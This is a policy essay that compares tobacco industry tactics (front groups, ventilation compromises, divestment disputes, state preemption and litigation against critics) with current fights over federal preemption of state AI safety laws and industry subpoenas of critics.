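In one document, Philip Morris called the hospitality industry its "greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", since the company sold few of its products there. It therefore appealed to restaurant owners' fear of losing customers, telling them through trade associations that smoking bans would hurt their business. When a city proposed a ban, the company sent lobbyists and public relations firms to oppose it. If the local trade association wouldn't help, the tobacco industry could create another.

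The tobacco industry had already used a restaurant association to fight a smoking ban in Beverly Hills in 1987. The city council was about to approve California's first complete ban on smoking in restaurants when the new Beverly Hills Restaurant Association began to object. The association didn't disclose that a public relations firm had created it for the industry. After the ban took effect, the association claimed that business had fallen by 30%, and the council replaced the ban with separate smoking and non-smoking sections. Sales tax records later showed no effect on restaurants' revenue.

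By the early 2000s, the tobacco industry was funding and working with more than 65 hospitality groups in the United States. But the California Restaurant Association supported a statewide smoking ban, largely because its members worried that employees would sue them over secondhand smoke.

Philip Morris extended the campaign abroad through hotel and restaurant associations. In 1994 it paid $200,000 to HORECA, an international association of hotels, restaurants and cafes. It had also given $20,000 towards a policy paper by HOTREC, which lobbied European institutions for the same kinds of businesses. HOTREC's officials wanted the money without being linked to tobacco, so they suggested that the support come in the name of Kraft Jacobs Suchard, Philip Morris's food business, or remain as discreet as possible.

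*The so-called "Spanish model"* describes three versions of the international campaign. "Courtesy of Choice" offered separate smoking and non-smoking rooms with ventilation, "Traditional Hospitality" was for small bars with no separate rooms, and "A Smoking Place" provided lounges in large spaces such as airports. According to *Smoke Rings*, a study of tobacco and the Olympic Games, Philip Morris also promoted Atlanta as a "Model City of Accommodation" before the 1996 Games. Almost 1,000 businesses displayed its signs, and a quarter of restaurants enlarged their smoking areas.

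Ventilation made the compromise look practical. The industry worked with consultants who sat on technical committees and advised businesses, often without disclosing who paid them. Ventilation can make smoke less noticeable, but it doesn't protect people from its toxic effects. The website for Philip Morris's ventilation program said that it did "not purport to address health effects". The equipment was also politically useful, because an owner who had just paid for it would have another reason to oppose a ban that made it unnecessary.

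### Did smoking bans hurt restaurants and bars?

Owners had some reason to worry, because smokers in a town with a ban could eat in a neighboring town without one. The best way to test the forecasts is to compare tax receipts or employment before and after a ban, adjusting for the state of the economy and for changes in places without a ban. Asking owners what they expect or how they think business is going is much easier, but those who oppose a ban may exaggerate, and those who have heard repeated warnings may blame the ban for an ordinary bad month.

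In a 2003 review that *The Control of Environmental Tobacco Smoke* also cites, Michelle Scollo and colleagues compared the methods, funding and conclusions of 97 studies on the economic effects of smoking bans. Of the studies with tobacco industry support, 94% reported losses, while none of the others did. Studies that found losses had four times the odds of relying on a subjective measure and 20 times the odds of not being peer reviewed. Industry funding went along with weaker methods in this review, though it doesn't prove a study wrong. All the best-designed studies found that bans had either no effect or a positive effect on sales or employment.

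Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *The Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Laws on Restaurants and Bars* (Loomis, Shafer and van Hasselt, 2013) used quarterly sales and employment data from 2000 to 2010 to examine smoking bans in 216 cities and counties across eight states, as well as North Carolina's statewide law. Restaurant employment rose by about 1% in West Virginia, and there was no significant change in the other eight states. Several of these states were not hostile to tobacco, so the finding isn't limited to places like California.

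The newest review, *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies*, covers 37 studies of tourism. Only 13 had designs strong enough to show cause and effect, and the studies that reported losses often had weak methods. One surveyed California hotel managers about their impressions without checking any financial records.

Some businesses can lose money even when the average effect is zero. A bar with no outdoor space and mostly smoking customers might well have suffered even if the city's bars as a whole did not. Casinos may be another exception. Economists found that gambling revenue in Delaware fell after the state banned smoking in 2002, when gamblers could still smoke at casinos in neighboring states.

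But the forecasts were wrong for most restaurants, and a Philip Morris lobbyist had reported privately that the claim of large losses was untrue. One of the company's analysts estimated in 1993 that manufacturers themselves would lose more than $1 billion in annual profits if bans led smokers to smoke three to five fewer cigarettes a day.

### What the accommodation campaign achieved

The campaign delayed and weakened many smoking bans. *The Control of Environmental Tobacco Smoke* says worries about business losses slowed the spread of bans at every level of American government. The industry also used its hospitality allies to seek state laws barring cities from passing stricter rules.

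Spain's compromise on smoking in bars lasted five years. From 2006 the law let the owners of small bars choose whether to allow smoking, and most allowed it. The government replaced this arrangement with a complete ban in 2011.

In New South Wales, Australia, pubs and clubs held off complete smoking bans for years. According to *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, an official described a view within government that confronting bars offered "no wins, and a lot of potential to lose". Almost everyone interviewed attributed the venues' power partly to political donations, although two political advisers denied this. This suggests that the tobacco companies gained most where their allies already had influence of their own.

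The alliances weakened as public opinion turned against smoking. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* examines a later proposal for smoke-free places across the European Union. The tobacco industry did not unite against the proposal, and the stigma that Philip Morris had tried to prevent made it harder to find allies, some of whom feared being associated with the industry. Tobacco-related organizations made 35 submissions to the consultation, compared with 81 from health groups.

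The campaign doesn't seem to have divided health groups in any lasting way. It confused them for a time in Pittsburgh, and weak compromise laws appealed to politicians who wanted to look as if they were acting. But the clearest early split was within the industry, between the Tobacco Institute and Philip Morris.

### Philip Morris and divestment

Philip Morris was so worried about stigma in the early 1990s that its senior managers seriously discussed leaving the tobacco business. They decided to improve the company's image instead, an effort that eventually led to its new name, Altria. Divestment threatened that image because a university or state that sold its tobacco shares was publicly declaring that it was wrong to profit from the company.

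Campaigners targeted medical schools early. Philip Morris used similar arguments at Johns Hopkins and Yale, emphasizing its financial contributions to the universities, according to a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) announcement of a study of the company's documents. Ruth Malone, the study's senior author, called divestment and industry research funding "two sides of the same coin". According to SourceWatch's *Divestment of tobacco industry funds*, the industry only implied that it would withhold grants, and it tried to keep divestment quiet when a school did sell. Six of twelve leading medical schools sold their tobacco shares between 1989 and 2001. A university that relied on AI companies for grants or computing power could face similar pressure.

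Public pension funds had far more money. Campaigners began pressing them to divest in 1990, and their case grew stronger once states started suing tobacco companies in 1994. Campaigners argued that a state could hardly accuse a company of fraud and then depend on its profits to pay pensions.

Philip Morris wanted to keep the debate on fiduciary duty. It argued that a pension fund exists to pay pensions, so its members need high returns and its trustees may not sacrifice those returns for the public good. When California's treasurer, Phil Angelides, urged state funds to divest, the company replied that their managers had a "fiduciary responsibility" and that professional investors widely held its stock, according to California Healthline's *State Treasurer Wants Funds to Divest From Tobacco Stocks*.

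The argument could move a decision from trustees to politicians. The Motley Fool reported that in 1997 the Massachusetts treasurer, Joe Malone, insisted he could vote for divestment only if the law changed. The legislature changed it that year. SourceWatch counts seven states that divested between 1996 and 2000 and at least 18 others where attempts failed.

Philip Morris also paid for expert support. *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* (Wander and Malone, 2007) compares two reports by Wilshire Associates, an influential investment adviser. In the first, Wilshire told Washington State's investment board that any value tobacco shares added to a portfolio was too small to measure. Within a year, it wrote a report for Philip Morris that appeared to praise tobacco as an investment and dismiss portfolios without it.

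Both reports could be right about the numbers. If tobacco made up 1% of a fund's shares and beat the rest by five percentage points a year, it would be an excellent investment but would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the fund's annual return, which ordinary market movements would easily hide. A trustee who saw only the Philip Morris version would be misled about how much divestment would affect the fund. Wander and Malone concluded that Wilshire had broken accepted standards of truthfulness and transparency.

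The work also created a conflict of interest. In January 2001, while Wilshire was advising the University of California's governing board on whether to exclude tobacco shares, a student journalist, Parke (2001), revealed in *Divestment report being questioned* that Philip Morris had funded Wilshire's 1997 study. The university excluded tobacco that year anyway.

### What divestment cost CalPERS

The fiduciary argument was self-serving, but it had some basis. CalPERS, the pension system for California's public employees, voted in 2000 to sell its tobacco shares. Wilshire later calculated that the decision had cost the fund $3.581 billion in investment gains by June 2018, or about 1% of its assets, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly*. That is roughly $200 million a year.

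UCSF (2016) raised Wilshire's earlier work for Philip Morris as a possible conflict of interest. That work is a reason to distrust the firm's opinion on whether to buy tobacco shares again, but it matters less for its estimate of past returns, which others could check against market prices.

Greenhalgh (2018) argues in *The investment of public funds in tobacco* that divestment doesn't appear to have cost funds money, because they can buy shares with similar characteristics instead. CalPERS is a large exception, because it sold when lawsuits had depressed tobacco shares, which then recovered. The loss doesn't make the decision imprudent, since nobody in 2000 could be sure how the lawsuits would end.

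Many funds had used those lawsuits to justify selling. A spokeswoman for one fund said in The New York Sun's *Big Funds Eye Reinvesting in Tobacco Firms* that the social benefit was "icing on the cake". Once the legal risk had subsided, the fund considered buying the shares back. Campaigners who win over trustees with a financial argument may lose their support when prices recover.

In 2016 CalPERS staff recommended lifting the fund's ban on tobacco investments. The investment committee rejected the recommendation 9 to 3 and extended the ban to outside managers, who still held about $550 million in tobacco investments, according to Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*. In *California has a weird definition of social responsibility*, Cohen objected that the fund was putting moral purity ahead of pensioners' returns and noted that tobacco was legal.

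### From tobacco shares to anti-ESG laws

Opponents of fossil fuel divestment made much the same case. Robert Klausner, a pension lawyer who advised CalPERS, told Vermont officials that selling fossil fuel shares would hurt their pension systems and deprive the state of "a seat at the table" on climate policy. Naked Capitalism's *CalPERS’ Fiduciary Counsel Robert Klausner, Calls CalPERS’ Divestiture of Tobacco Stocks* (2016) connected this testimony to the tobacco dispute. *Imagining sustainable energy and mobility transitions* found similar statements among opponents of divestment, including the claim that campaigners didn't understand finance.

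Anti-ESG politicians took over the complaint that fund managers were pursuing politics with other people's savings. The tobacco industry had also tried to turn this complaint into law. SourceWatch reports that the industry promoted bans on considering social concerns when managing government funds, and that some states made it harder to exclude tobacco shares. These proposals closely resembled the financial-factors rule that Kansas adopted in 2023.

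Energy-boycott laws are harder to reconcile with Philip Morris's argument. In *Keenan v. Russ*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled against one of them on much the same principle that the company had urged trustees to follow.

Tobacco companies seem never to have won a law punishing banks that refused to deal with them, although many states barred employers from rejecting job applicants because they smoked. The companies have since lost more investors. Norway's government pension fund excluded tobacco in 2010, and Greenhalgh counts 41 Australian pension funds with tobacco-free policies by the end of 2017. By August 2024, 210 institutions managing more than $18 trillion had signed a pledge to withhold investment and financial services from the industry, according to *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*. The $18 trillion is everything the signatories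 manage, not the amount they would otherwise have invested in tobacco.

BNP Paribas announced a tobacco-free policy in 2017 that covered lending, investment and insurance. In 2022, Texas put the bank on its restricted list over fossil fuels, but the state's SB 13 does not protect cigarette makers that the bank turns away.

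## Preemption in tobacco control and AI regulation

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. Tobacco companies asked state legislatures to stop cities from restricting smoking. Since 2025, AI companies and their political allies have asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

### Why an industry moves the fight upward

A national company has trouble influencing a city council, whose members live among their voters and can win office with little money. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that voters outweigh lobbyists and donors more often in local politics. Campaigners who lose in nine cities and win in the tenth can also use that city's experience to persuade the others. The industry has to keep winning in every city unless a state law overrides all the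 local ones.

Preemption also blocks ordinances that nobody has proposed yet. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of the tobacco industry's political activity, calls this "foreclosing the legislative space" and distinguishes it from defeating, delaying or weakening a particular proposal.

In public, the tobacco industry usually argued through other organizations that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field". A restaurant just inside a city's boundary might well agree. But the industry wanted weak statewide smoking bans, and a strong one would also have put businesses on equal terms.

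### Local smoking laws and the states that blocked them

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that preemption bills often appeared soon after the first city in a state adopted or considered a smoking ordinance. Many of the bills combined a ban on stronger local rules with statewide restrictions full of exemptions.

These laws multiplied in the 1990s. By the end of 2001, 18 states blocked local restrictions in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal its law, and eight others later repealed theirs at least in part. A few states adopted new ones in the meantime, and 12 still had them at the end of 2011. Repeal has since slowed. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 11 states barred local smoke-free workplace laws throughout 1999–2021.

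In 2001, states with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, compared with 81 in other states. The difference was not statistically significant because the number varied so much from state to state. Mowery and colleagues found that smokers in the preempted states were significantly less supportive of smoke-free places. They think local debates and living under a ban change smokers' minds. That is plausible, but smokers in states with tobacco-friendly legislatures may also have been more attached to tobacco in the first place.

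Oregon is a better comparison because its law left existing local ordinances in force. An earlier study, which Mowery and colleagues describe, found that nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers had more of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies where the state had blocked local rules than where older ordinances still applied.

The local laws passed after repeal also suggest that preemption had held cities back. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so afterwards. Louisiana went from none to 21. Nevada and Rhode Island had none even after repeal, but some states adopted a statewide smoking ban when they repealed preemption, which gave cities less reason to act.

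### Proposition 188

California was a difficult place for the tobacco industry. In 1988 its voters approved a tax of 25 cents a pack and reserved a fifth of the money for programs to reduce tobacco use, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*. Hundreds of local smoking ordinances followed, and in July 1994 the governor signed a ban on smoking in most indoor workplaces.

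Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had meanwhile prepared Proposition 188 for that November's ballot, and the National Smokers Alliance helped collect signatures for it. The measure would have repealed the local ordinances, overridden the new workplace ban, and replaced them with a statewide smoking ban that had large exceptions. Restaurants and employers could have allowed smoking in areas that met a ventilation standard, and bars would have been exempt. The measure would also have raised penalties for selling tobacco to minors.

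Billboards promoted the measure as "tough statewide smoking restrictions", which was true of its text but misleading about its effect. A voter who wanted less smoking could easily have voted yes by mistake. The companies spent almost $19 million, but about 71% of voters rejected the measure.

The official ballot title included the words "Local Preemption", and opponents made sure voters knew who was funding the campaign for it. Preemption is less visible in a legislature, where the clause can be a few lines in a long bill. Californians had also heard years of publicly funded advertising against the industry. The result is therefore weak evidence of how preemption fares when it isn't put to voters.

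The surviving workplace ban also limited what cities could do, but it was much stronger than Proposition 188 and still let them add some restrictions. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study that found 16 loopholes in the state law, of which local governments had closed an average of six by 2018.

### Smoker protection laws

Tobacco companies also supported limits on private employers. Smoker protection laws bar employers from firing or refusing to hire people because they smoke outside work. Patel and Schmidt (2017), in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*, counted 29 states and the District of Columbia with such laws, nearly all enacted in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Only seven states covered every employee. The others made exceptions, often for firefighters and police officers or for nonprofits such as cancer charities.

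The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lobbied for many of these laws, arguing that what people do at home is private. In 1988 Philip Morris granted it $75,000 a year for three years for work on civil liberties in the workplace, and an ACLU official wrote that the two had worked closely on particular legislation. The sponsor of New Hampshire's bill said that a Philip Morris lobbyist, a former speaker of the state's House, had brought it forward.

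*Smoking or My Job?*, a study of news coverage, goes further and says the industry "initiated and funded" the ACLU's efforts. The coverage rarely showed this connection. About 22% of news items mentioned the ACLU or other libertarian organizations, and 8% mentioned the tobacco industry. But the ACLU could have reached the same position without the money, because it also objects to employers controlling other off-duty behavior.

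Patel and Schmidt disapprove of some of the lobbying but support the laws. About 45% of unemployed people smoked, compared with 28% of full-time workers, so refusing to hire smokers falls hardest on those who most need a job. Employers had a financial argument for refusing, since estimates put the extra cost of a smoker at roughly $5,000 a year in health care and lost productivity, but Patel and Schmidt think fairness matters more.

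These laws are an early example of states forbidding private exclusion over a stigmatized product, though they protected the people who used the product and not the companies that made it. Eight states worded their laws broadly enough to cover lawful products or activities in general. In those states, an employer that rejected applicants for using a chatbot at home might already have a legal problem.

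### The moratorium and the executive order

AI companies faced their first serious regulation from states, so the equivalent move was to ask Congress for preemption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Opponents included Republican governors and child-safety groups. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced state law with "essentially nothing".

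Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt failed too, and in December President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. Because a president can't repeal state laws by decree, the order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

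In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its law on discrimination by algorithms, and the Justice Department joined the case. The legislature replaced the law with one that Bullock describes as more business-friendly. Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the state's retreat from it.

Three other state laws matter most for frontier AI companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main terms.

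| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

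### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. States would keep their general laws to prevent fraud and protect children, and their power over where data centers go.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that offered more in return for preemption. It would have required federal safety reporting and licensed auditors to check developers' work. It would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

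The draft's reach depends on how courts read those words. Bullock thinks they would look at what a law does in practice, so a state couldn't avoid preemption by regulating a model's sale if the model would have to be trained differently to be sold legally. He cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would preempt a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly several states' rules on chatbots and children.

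The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July, when they introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

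Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms.

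The draft would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license, and AI companies could pay them if the fee didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that a catastrophe from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control was foreseeable and imminent. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

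Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He has a point about current powers. On June 12 the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The draft would presumably stop the government from doing this again without a judge's approval. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that, but it also has a fair complaint about due process if the government can withdraw its product without a hearing.

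The criticism of the evaluators is harder to answer. Stanciuc reports Bullock as saying that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. But Bullock considers the auditing provisions in Illinois's law well designed and still expects a similar race to the bottom there, because companies also pay their auditors under that law. The draft therefore looks worse when compared with the FRONTIER Act than with the state law it would displace.

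Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and answers that a circulated bill still shows legislators what a company would accept. Anthropic conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

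AI companies also disagree about state regulation. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

### The case for one national standard

A restaurant chain can follow different smoking rules in different cities, but it is impractical for an AI developer to train a different frontier model for each state. If one large state imposes a costly rule on training, the developer will probably follow it everywhere, and people in the other 49 states will live with a rule they had no vote on. The worst risks, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, also extend beyond the state where the model was trained.

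Bullock points out that Washington also has far more technical staff, experience with complicated regulation and authority over national security than the states. Illinois can require an audit, but it would struggle to license auditors and keep revising the standards they use. California's law lets a company comply with a vague safety framework, and Bullock cites xAI's as an example. A federal agency could set a minimum quality for every company's framework. Without such an agency, there may be more improvised decisions like the one about Fable 5.

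This is a good argument for federal regulation, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping the states from regulating. Congress could set a floor and let states go further, as it did when it raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research suggesting that the national age limit helped poorer counties that state laws had left out. Developers would still face different state rules above a federal floor, so supporters of preemption have to show that those differences would do more harm than the loss of protection.

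States have also supplied most of the ideas. The June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, much as states had copied smoking restrictions from cities. Bullock worries that preemption would stop this process just as AI becomes more dangerous, because Congress has a much harder time passing AI laws than state legislatures do. A three-year ban would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 in response to problems nobody has seen yet.

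### Telling a federal standard from a ban on state action

Bullock supports what he calls "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress replaces state rules on a subject with robust federal rules on the same subject. One way to test a bill against this standard is to list the state duties it would cancel and check whether it replaces each with a federal duty at least as strong. An agency must have the money and power to enforce the new duties, and the old ones should stay in force until it does. States should also remain free to act on anything the bill leaves out.

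| Proposal | What it would cancel | What it would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 188 (1994) | Local smoking ordinances and a state workplace ban | A weaker statewide law |
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI-specific state laws | Almost nothing |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft (June 2026) | State laws specifically regulating AI development | Stronger safety reporting and audits, but no child-safety rules |
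| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Some disclosure, evaluation and reporting laws | Federal rules on evaluation, without licensing for evaluators |

The moratorium fails completely. Proposition 188 also fails because its restrictions, though real, were weaker than those it would have removed. The June draft passes on catastrophic risk but fails on the other subjects its wording would probably reach. Anthropic's draft comes closer to preempting only the subjects it regulates, but it lacks standards for evaluators, so it is hard to be confident that its audits would be worth much.

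The FRONTIER Act is the best candidate to pass, though the whistleblower gap would be a drawback if the bill displaced California's protections. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow.

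## Lawsuits and subpoenas against an industry's critics

A company that objects to a campaign can sue the campaigners. If it is already in court with someone else, it can also send the campaigners a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. State attorneys general have done much the same to climate groups. Either tactic can cost a critic a great deal even if the company never wins.

### How legal process burdens a critic

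Suppose a nonprofit with three employees receives a subpoena for every document it has about a company it has criticized. Someone has to search years of emails, texts and notes, and a lawyer has to decide what the group may withhold. If the group refuses to comply, it may have to defend the refusal in court. The company pays lawyers too, but for a large company the bill is a tiny share of its budget.

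Energy Transfer, which developed the Dakota Access oil pipeline, subpoenaed a small media nonprofit, Unicorn Riot, for footage and documents about protests against the pipeline. The group fought the subpoena up to the Minnesota Supreme Court, which refused to make it release its newsgathering material. But the court also ruled that a judge could order a privilege log, a list of the withheld documents with the reason for withholding each. A group can therefore face a lot of paperwork even if it doesn't have to release its material. Unicorn Riot has raised $43,237 from 1,093 donations for its legal costs.

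A subpoena can also expose donors and confidential contacts. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists because members could face reprisals. Critics of companies can make a similar argument, but they usually need a lawyer to make it. A whistleblower who hears about the subpoena can't know how the judge will rule and may stop talking to the critics.

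Some of the damage happens outside court. Insurers may refuse to cover a group in a dispute, and allies may decline to sign its next open letter. This caution is hard to measure because people who stay away from a campaign rarely say why.

### What anti-SLAPP laws do

Anti-SLAPP laws protect critics from suits that serve to silence them. Most of these laws don't require judges to decide why a company sued, which is hard to tell. The critic can ask the court to dismiss the suit early by showing that it arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The company must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning. In many states, the exchange of evidence stops while the judge decides, and a company that fails has to pay the critic's legal fees.

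Most US states have an anti-SLAPP law, but North Dakota and the federal government do not. Federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws, because federal rules already set out what a plaintiff must show at each stage of a case. Elon Musk's company X sued two groups that had published reports about hateful content on its platform. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly under that state's anti-SLAPP law. X sued Media Matters in federal court in Texas, where judges don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. The judge let the case proceed, and Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees that May. The two groups' reports were different, so the law may not fully explain the different outcomes.

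Anti-SLAPP laws usually don't help against subpoenas, because a subpoena contains no legal claim for a judge to dismiss. The recipient of a federal subpoena can object in writing, and the sender then has to ask a court to enforce it. Federal rules require the sender to take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden on the recipient, and a court can penalize a sender who doesn't. But the recipient still has to hire a lawyer before using these protections.

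The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP directive in 2024. It lets people and groups based in the EU seek compensation in their home courts for abusive suits brought against them outside the EU. Governments had until May 2026 to put it into national law. Germany's bill was still before its parliament in August, and Greenpeace criticizes the bill as too weak in *Anti-SLAPP-Richtlinie* (2025, since updated).

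### R.J. Reynolds and the Joe Camel study

In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a study by Paul Fischer of the Medical College of Georgia and colleagues. They had asked 229 children aged three to six to match logos with pictures of products. About 30% of the three-year-olds and 91% of the six-year-olds matched Joe Camel, R.J. Reynolds's cartoon mascot, with a cigarette.

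Janet Mangini, a San Francisco lawyer, sued R.J. Reynolds over the Joe Camel campaign. The company subpoenaed Fischer, who was neither a party nor an expert witness in the case, and demanded his research records, including the children's names and telephone numbers. Fischer resisted, and the company turned to Georgia's open-records law, which applied to him because he worked for a public college. He eventually had to hand over research records, and he left the college for private medical practice.

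R.J. Reynolds had a legitimate reason to examine a study that its opponents were using against it. But it could have checked the scores and the method without knowing who the children were, so its demand for their identities is much harder to justify. Despite the subpoena, the company retired Joe Camel in 1997 and settled Mangini's suit for $10 million.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to oppose the Dakota Access pipeline, which crosses the Missouri River just upstream. Campaigners also urged banks to stop financing the project. The pipeline company Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace and others in federal court in 2017 under a law written to fight organized crime. A judge dismissed that case in February 2019, and the company filed a new one in state court within days.

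In the new suit, Energy Transfer accused Greenpeace of helping protesters trespass, damage equipment and obstruct construction. It also accused the group of defamation and of interfering with its business, partly by making false statements that damaged its relations with lenders. The disputed statements included claims that the company had deliberately desecrated burial grounds. Greenpeace replied that it had repeated what the tribe and others were already saying in public.

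The company sued three separate organizations, and the evidence against them differed considerably:

- **Greenpeace USA** sent staff to the camps, helped train protesters in nonviolent direct action and provided supplies. Energy Transfer said these included lockboxes, which protesters use to chain themselves to equipment. Greenpeace said that it had played a small part in a protest led by Indigenous people.
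- **Greenpeace International**, based in Amsterdam, said that its only involvement was signing an open letter to banks, along with more than 500 other organizations.
- **Greenpeace Fund** raises money and makes grants. It said it had no part in the protests.

On March 19, 2025, after a trial of more than three weeks, the jury found all three liable and awarded about $667 million. Greenpeace USA owed roughly $404 million, and the other two owed about $131 million each. In October, Judge James Gion cut the total to $345 million, partly because some of the damages overlapped. Even the reduced sum is about 15 times the total assets Greenpeace USA reported for the end of 2024.

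Greenpeace asked for a new trial, preferably in Cass County, at the other end of the state. It argued that many people in Morton County had bad memories of the protests, that the local economy depended on energy, and that before the trial residents had received mailers criticizing the protesters. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reported that Gion refused on November 2. He noted that every juror had promised under oath to be impartial, and he worried that a second long trial would delay other cases in Cass County for years. He left Greenpeace's claims that he had made legal errors to the appeal. Greenpeace (2026) announced the same day that it would take the case to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

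Energy Transfer says the denial confirms the jury's unanimous finding that "Greenpeace is responsible for the harm it caused". The company has long said the case is about unlawful conduct, not free speech. That is a reasonable description of the trespass claims, since the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who helps others damage equipment, but a poor description of a claim based on a letter to banks.

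A committee of lawyers and scholars who observed all 18 days of the trial called it fundamentally unfair, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). In a 40-page report, the committee accused the judge of bias and said the evidence didn't support the damages. The committee was hardly neutral, though it calls itself independent. One member, Steven Donziger, had won a $9.5 billion judgment against Chevron in Ecuador, which a US court later found he had obtained by fraud. The committee's criticisms may still be right, and the appeal will test some of them.

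Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam in February 2025. It accuses the company of abusing the American courts and relies partly on the EU directive. *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported in June that the case was moving forward. After a decision by the North Dakota Supreme Court in May, Judge Gion ordered the group in August to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the North Dakota suit has no legal foundation. He also barred it from seeking money that would offset the jury's verdict.

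Gion has no authority over a Dutch court, but he can penalize Greenpeace International if it disobeys him. If it obeys, the Dutch case loses much of its financial value. The group might still be able to seek compensation for the federal suit that Energy Transfer lost in 2019.

The appeal matters beyond Greenpeace because of the claims about banks. If the North Dakota Supreme Court upheld only the damages for what happened at the protest sites, campaigners would have to be more careful about training and supplying protesters, but they could still urge a bank to drop a company. If the court also upheld the award against Greenpeace International, anyone who signed a letter to lenders would have to worry about whether they could defend every statement in it against a defamation suit.

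In *Energy Transfer's SLAPP*, written for Greenpeace International, Bigda argues that the company's retaliatory lawsuit has failed and has instead reshaped standards for financing fossil fuels. Greenpeace depends on donors, so it has good reason to sound confident. Smaller groups probably could not have survived nine years of litigation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and now owns a competitor. He has been fighting OpenAI in court since 2024 over its move towards a for-profit structure. In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment (OpenAI, 2025). Several nonprofits opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, and in August OpenAI began sending them subpoenas.

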